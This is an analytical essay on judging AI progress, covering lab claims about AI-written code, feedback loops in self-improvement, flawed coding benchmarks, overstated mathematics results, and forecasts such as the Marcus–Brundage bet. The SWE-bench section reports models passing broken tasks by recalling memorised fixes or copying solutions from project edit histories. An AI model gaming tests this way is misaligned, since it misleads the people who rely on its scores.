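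These findings are consistent with the steep rise in AI's coding ability. Writing code is only part of the job, and deciding what to build, checking it and finding people who want it have not sped up as much. Checking is the most obvious obstacle, and it will shrink if AI review turns out to catch mistakes as well as people do. Merge rates cannot settle whether it does, but comparing later failures in code that people reviewed with those in code that only AI reviewed could.

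### What the laboratories report about their own research

AI research matters more to the argument than other kinds of work. If current methods lack something essential, AI systems good enough at research might find it, and the wait for a new paradigm could be much shorter than Alexander's rule of thumb suggests.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Claude models rated the work, so the company was relying on its own product for the assessment. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene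 in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The share of work that AI does is easy to mistake for a gain in speed. If the 80% of code that Claude writes represented 80% of research labour, and that labour now took no time, progress would be five times as fast. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, progress would be 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before is compatible with that, because the estimate is uncertain and AI accounts for only part of the change. So the laboratories may well be right about how much code their models write, while the effect on progress is far smaller than fivefold.

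### An open research question and six days to answer it

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, tested the kind of research that these figures measure least. Most earlier evaluations either used narrow tasks that software could grade or sent AI-written papers to conference reviewers, who are overworked and inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave AI agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training.

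The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but did not make substantial progress on either research question. The original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may undervalue an approach unlike their own. Many capable doctoral students would also fail to answer an open question in six days. Still, the test separates the skills that matter here. METR's staff reached a similar verdict on the evaluations that models designed for them. The agents had to decide which experiments would answer these research questions and what the results meant, which was not the case for the open problems in mathematics that AI has solved.

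Zhao's study of failure rates is a small example of how people and AI currently divide research work. Zhao writes that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text. They also joined discussions about the direction of the research, but Zhao chose it.

Whether this division of labour can produce a new paradigm depends on how the ideas behind new paradigms arise. If the missing idea would come from trying thousands of variations on known designs, agents that do all the engineering could speed up the search enormously, and their lack of judgment would matter little. Anthropic's view that most progress comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks is consistent with this. If someone first has to notice that the field is asking the wrong question, as Sutton and LeCun believe it is, faster engineering would mostly take researchers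 to the limits of current methods sooner. That could help indirectly by making those limits obvious earlier.

### When improvement feeds on itself

AI's contribution to research can grow, even from a modest start, if each better model helps to build the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities.

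An example with invented numbers shows why the product matters. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI makes research 0.5% more productive, and a 1% increase in research productivity makes AI 0.8% better. The product of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.4, so an initial 1% improvement in AI leads to a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on. The total is 1% / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7%. With a product of 0.9, the total would be 10%. If the product is 1 or more, each round of improvement is at least as large as the one before, and the improvement sustains itself.

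Cunningham and colleagues estimate roughly from existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. In the simple version, increasing the loops' strength from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the total only from 1.7% to 2.5%, while increasing it from 0.9 to 0.95 would raise the total from 10% to 20%. A laboratory could therefore see modest benefits from automation for years and then very large ones near the threshold, so the absence of a sustained doubling at Anthropic is weak evidence about what will happen later. The loops could also weaken if computing power became scarce or good ideas became harder to find.

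The model also separates narrow abilities from broad ones. AI systems could become very good at raising scores on AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. A loop confined to the narrow abilities might run quickly and produce excellent programs for training models, but bring little benefit to freelancers' clients or people who download software. Scores on research benchmarks would rise whether the gains were narrow or broad. Repeating the Remote Labor Index with each new generation of models, or counting useful releases along with lines of code, would help distinguish the two.

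## Telling real progress from hype

Most people hear about AI progress through headlines that give a number and the name of a test, and both can mislead. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned his fellow researchers about names. They often labelled parts of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL after what they hoped those parts would do, and he called such labels wishful mnemonics. A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and is most likely to fool himself. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements part of understanding.

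Mitchell extends the warning to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test, and to companies' claims about their products. An IBM executive once said that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. The same remedy works for benchmarks. The General Language Understanding Evaluation is a set of nine exercises with short English texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A headline saying that a computer had beaten people at these nine exercises would have been accurate, and would have surprised far fewer readers than the headlines about machines that understand language.

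### A coding test that was too strict and too familiar

For about 18 months from August 2024, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well AI writes software. SWE stands for software engineering, but the test consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, all in Python. A model gets the existing code and a description of a problem, and writes a fix. The fix counts if it passes tests hidden from the model. The test is called "Verified" because OpenAI hired experts in 2024 to review 1,699 problems from an older version, three experts to a problem, and remove the unfair ones.

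By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have meant that the models were nearing the limit of their ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed, each checked by at least six engineers. In 59.4% of these problems, the test or the description was so flawed that even an excellent programmer would probably fail. One test accepted only fixes containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem.

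That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all the flawed ones would score about 84%, the highest score that ability alone could earn. The leading models were already close to that score, so the slowdown was partly due to flaws in the test.

The models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from three companies about each problem, and all three reproduced details of some of the original fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the gain of the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them through lucky guesses.

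OpenAI had a motive to find fault with the benchmark, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9%. But Epoch AI did its own review and also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, and OpenAI later found fault with a test it had itself recommended.

That test was SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, which found about 30% of the tasks broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test. An outsider checked the whole set and, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

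The flaws could lower or raise a model's score. Most of the broken tasks rejected good solutions or misled the model, but some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. Engineers judged lax tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. A model that passed every sound task and every lax one but failed the rest would therefore score between 75% and 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the other broken tasks by guessing an unstated requirement or by remembering or finding the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

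The models still got a great deal better at this kind of work. Even if they had gone from failing all 249 broken tasks to passing all of them, that would explain only 34 points of the 57-point rise, and the other 23 would have to come from sound tasks. OpenAI also found much less memorisation than in the older test. But the 80.3% is not a reliable measure of the share of such work the models can do.

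### Open problems and forgotten papers

Claims of progress can also mislead in mathematics, which looks safer than coding because a proof is either right or wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online catalogue of the more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. On Bloom's website "open" meant that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions in papers he had missed, some of them decades old.

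Finding those papers was useful, and mathematicians were glad to have them, because a proof can go unnoticed for years in an obscure journal under different terminology. The solutions were also correct. The claim failed because they were not new, which checking the proofs could not have revealed.

A Google DeepMind team that included Tony Feng then ran the kind of test that the announcement lacked. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) describes how the team gave a Gemini-based system 700 of the problems that Bloom listed as open. Experts graded 200 of its candidate solutions and found 137 fundamentally flawed and another 50 correct only on a reading of the problem that missed its point. For eight of the remaining 13, the literature already contained a solution, so the system had apparently produced something new on five of the 700 problems. The team suspected that the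 problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

In early 2026, a mathematician could expect the system to produce an occasional real find among many confidently stated mistakes. The results on all 700 problems show this much better than the five new solutions alone, which would make good publicity.

Progress since then has been quick. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a review of her own forecasts, Ajeya Cotra reports that by August AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen real open questions, and that formal proof checkers had verified them. Checkers such as Lean test every step against the rules of logic, so a proof that passes is almost certainly valid.

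Lean does not test whether the formal statement matches the problem people care about. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean-checked proof of Erdős problem 124. The proof was valid, but the formal statement turned out to be easier than the version mathematicians had worked on, which was still open.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published the largest release so far, 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released, many of them with Lean proofs. TNW reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader still has to check that the statement is the right one and that nobody proved it earlier. When it doesn't, a specialist also has to check the argument, which can take weeks for a single paper. A manuscript that mentions a famous problem may also fall well short of solving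 it. One concerns a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, which is a long way from the Riemann hypothesis, and another gives a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one special class of objects.

The 722 figure is a count of documents. To judge the model's capability, one would compare the number of confirmed new results with the number of problems it attempted, as Feng's team did.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

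Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and credit is harder to assign. Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts can be true, because "helped discover" can mean anything from having the central idea to running one analysis. But the dispute affects how much we can conclude about AI from the episode. If Claude started from data and ideas that already contained most of the answer, the result shows that it is a good research assistant. To find out whether it can discover such a system on its own, someone would have to give it only what was known before the group's work and see how far it gets.

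### What to ask about a result

These cases went wrong in different ways, and a few questions would have caught most of the trouble.

One question to ask about a claim of progress is who measured it. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's published figure for May was more than 80% of merged code. Outsiders can't check either number. Cherny may have been counting differently, but his offhand number was higher than the one the company later published, and it is the kind that gets repeated.

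It also helps to ask which tasks the system attempted, how many it failed, and what help it had. Help includes answers in the training data, a colleague's unpublished findings, and the harness. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, and nothing else differed.

The choice of baseline can change the verdict even when nobody disputes the facts. Cotra had given an 80% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI system would play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which she thinks is not far from a child's time. She also estimates that Fable learned the game more efficiently, because a child's brain does much more computing than the model does. Her comparison leaves out the model's training, and including it would lead to the conclusion that the child learned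 more efficiently.

The last question is whether anyone has repeated the result, and what exactly they repeated. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, so OpenAI had reported them honestly. But rerunning the same broken tasks could not show that they were broken. People had to read the tasks to find that out.

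### Marcus's wall, claim by claim

The best-known claim from doubters of deep learning is the title of an essay Gary Marcus published in Nautilus in March 2022, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The essay contains several separate claims, and some have held up much better than others.

Marcus begins with a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus points out that not one radiologist had been replaced when he wrote, and that is still true. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast.

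He then lists mistakes. GPT-3, asked to continue a story in which a thirsty person adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice, had the person drink it and die. The example described GPT-3 fairly but was a poor way to predict how its successors would do, since they do not make that mistake. He also mocks InstructGPT, a newer OpenAI system, for inventing expert opinions about the benefits of eating a sock. InstructGPT's training method led to ChatGPT before the year was out. Language models still make things up with confidence, so he had found a real weakness, but he took it as a sign that the approach was failing just before it succeeded with the public.

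His points about scaling laws were well supported, and many optimists now make them too. The laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension, and they are observations that might stop holding.

Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall has held up worse than his other claims. He wrote that it might already be near a point of diminishing returns, and cited studies in which larger models improved little at reasoning, common sense and truthfulness. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 86% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where GPT-3 had scored 44% and guessing earns 25%. Reasoning improved greatly after that. Much of the later gain came from reinforcement learning while pre-training stood still, so a wall of the kind he described may have existed for a while. But it came after GPT-4, and developers found a way round it.

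His remedy was to combine networks with explicit symbols. He cited NetHack, a dungeon game that is different every time, at which a hand-written program had just beaten the best deep learning entry by three to one. More than two years later, in the BALROG tests of November 2024, the best language model still got less than 2% of the way through the game. Whether later successes with other unfamiliar games count against him depends on whether a network that writes programs is a symbolic system.

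Marcus has since described the essay more narrowly. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, and R&D World quotes him saying he had argued that scaling would "not solve the core problems". Those claims are in the essay and are still open. But in the title he claimed that deep learning "is hitting" a wall. He had also written in *Deep Learning*, a 2018 paper, that the field "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. If a forecaster can keep renewing a prediction that a trend will stop at some point, the prediction is bound to look good eventually.

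### Keeping score

Counting correct predictions doesn't show who forecasts AI progress best, because some predictions are easy to get right. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus reports that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true, but many of them said only that something would not happen that year. If each of 17 predictions has a 90% chance of being right, a forecaster with no special insight can expect to get about 15 right. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by the blogger davegoldblatt, used AI models to grade 2,218 of Marcus's claims. This much larger sample doesn't correct for easy predictions either, and the graders are the kind of system whose reliability Marcus disputes.

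A prediction is informative when other people expected something else. By that standard, the doubters did badly on benchmarks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting other subjects) to make predictions about the next few years. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. An AI system did so in July 2025. Both groups also thought it unlikely that models would do as well as they did on three other well-known tests. The institute reported in 2026 that the median expert on its current panel still seems to substantially underestimate progress on benchmarks.

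Individual sceptics have had similar trouble. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, two forecasters bet in 2022 that no more than one of a list of milestones would be reached by the end of 2025, and one of them later wrote that they would very probably lose. In early 2025, the LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* complained that Marcus was listing errors that newer models no longer made. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting, at every generation since GPT-2, that the next would be more intelligent. Alexander is arguing against Pinker, but the pattern he describes is fairly common.

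Optimists' predictions have missed by at least as much. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and *2025 in AI predictions* rates this as mostly false. It also records a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did.

The most detailed optimistic forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that five researchers published in April 2025, in which AI systems surpass people at most cognitive work in 2027. The researchers graded their forecast in February 2026. According to Observer, they found that progress had gone at roughly two-thirds of the pace they expected, and they moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. The earlier date fits the slower pace, since the roughly 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 become 48 at two-thirds speed, which leads to spring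 2029. They deserve credit for stating measurable expectations and reporting the shortfall. Still, two-thirds of an extremely fast pace is fast, and most people who called the scenario absurd in 2025 did not write down how much slower they thought progress would be.

Cotra's scorecard for 2026 shows that AI progress varies widely by the kind of task. For each of five areas, she had named one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one to which she gave 20%. By August, AI was far ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, with several systems having earned perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad. Video and logistics were about on schedule, and organising a wedding with 100 guests was still far out of reach. Overall, she thinks milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, whereas the year before she had slightly overestimated progress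 on benchmarks. She notes that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI, and that she relied heavily on two AI models to do the scoring.

### What researchers say when asked

Surveys seem to offer an alternative to individual records. Critics of scaling most often quote a survey from a March 2025 report on the future of the field by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In that survey, 76% of the researchers who responded thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

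The question was about a method and did not specify a date. Someone who expects a new idea in 2028 and AGI in 2032 would answer "unlikely", as would someone who expects no AGI this century. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were only months old, and respondents could see them as more scaling or as the new idea that scaling needed. About two-thirds of the 475 participants worked at universities, where few people have trained a very large model. These academics may know less about the newest systems than company researchers do, but they also have less of a financial stake in the answer.

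In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI strictly, as a system better than professionals in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

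It is easy to overlook that these forecasts are conditional. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, then its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is only about 40%. The date by which these experts think AGI is more likely than not is therefore later than the one in headlines. On the other hand, the experts come from a group that has been underestimating progress on benchmarks. How far to correct for this depends on whether people who misjudge when AI will solve olympiad problems also misjudge when it will be able to do people's jobs.

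The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the forecasters' expertise does. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same about every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be nearly the same, but they are 69 years apart. Perhaps people picture separate skills when they read "task" and a whole working life when they read "occupation".

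The date of a survey also matters. A year earlier, the forecast from the same question about tasks was 2060. It moved 13 years closer in the year that ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Either those systems gave respondents a lot of new evidence, or the earlier answers had little basis.

The forecasting site Metaculus separates two definitions of general AI. Its "weakly general" AI must pass a set of tests on a computer, such as briefly imitating a person and passing a school mathematics exam. Its "general" AI must also do things like assemble a model car from written instructions. One median forecast put the first in September 2027 and the second in November 2030, and in late July 2026 the medians were August 2028 and October 2032. The choice of definition therefore changes the forecast date by three or four years, compared with one or two years for ordinary changes of opinion.

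### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

A bet forces both sides to settle such matters in advance. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published one on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

- Four are things one might expect of an ordinary adult: following a new film, following a new novel, writing obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing anything, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
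- Two need an expert: persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines written from a plain description.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The two men left out physical tasks. Systems may be adapted to each task at modest cost, roughly up to a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten unrelated systems do not count. A panel that both men accept will judge the results, which can take months. They also softened the proof task after a mathematician raised concerns. It now covers only proofs that rest on results already in formal libraries or within easy reach of them, and a system has to get all 20 papers right.

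If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. Both men have since promised to donate their own stake whatever happens, so the bet now decides only who picks the charities.

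The bet's terms explain much of this. Three of the ten tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, and a system that fails all three can complete at most seven. If a system has an independent 20% chance at each of those three and a 90% chance at each of the other seven, its chance of completing at least eight is about 27%. The *Miles Brundage* entry in an index of Scott Alexander's blog quotes Alexander as agreeing that Brundage "let Gary off too easily", because Marcus's public statements suggest that AI is mostly hype, while the bet requires prize-winning work.

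With about a year to go, the bet is undecided. Marcus wrote at the end of 2025 that no system had managed more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". A chatbot can already discuss a new novel, but there is disagreement over whether it does so reliably enough, and the judges will have to decide how many mistakes are too many. Events in 2026 have helped Brundage most on video games and on checking proofs by computer, and least on books and screenplays. Planned Obsolescence still calls AI agents' writing poor, and doubts that by the end of the year the agents will be able to write up their own mathematics well enough for a leading journal.

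Marcus and Brundage agree that completing eight out of ten tasks would be strong evidence of general ability. A lower score would be harder to interpret. Brundage would lose the bet if a system completed seven tasks but failed the three involving prizes, even though that system would have done more of the list than almost any person could.
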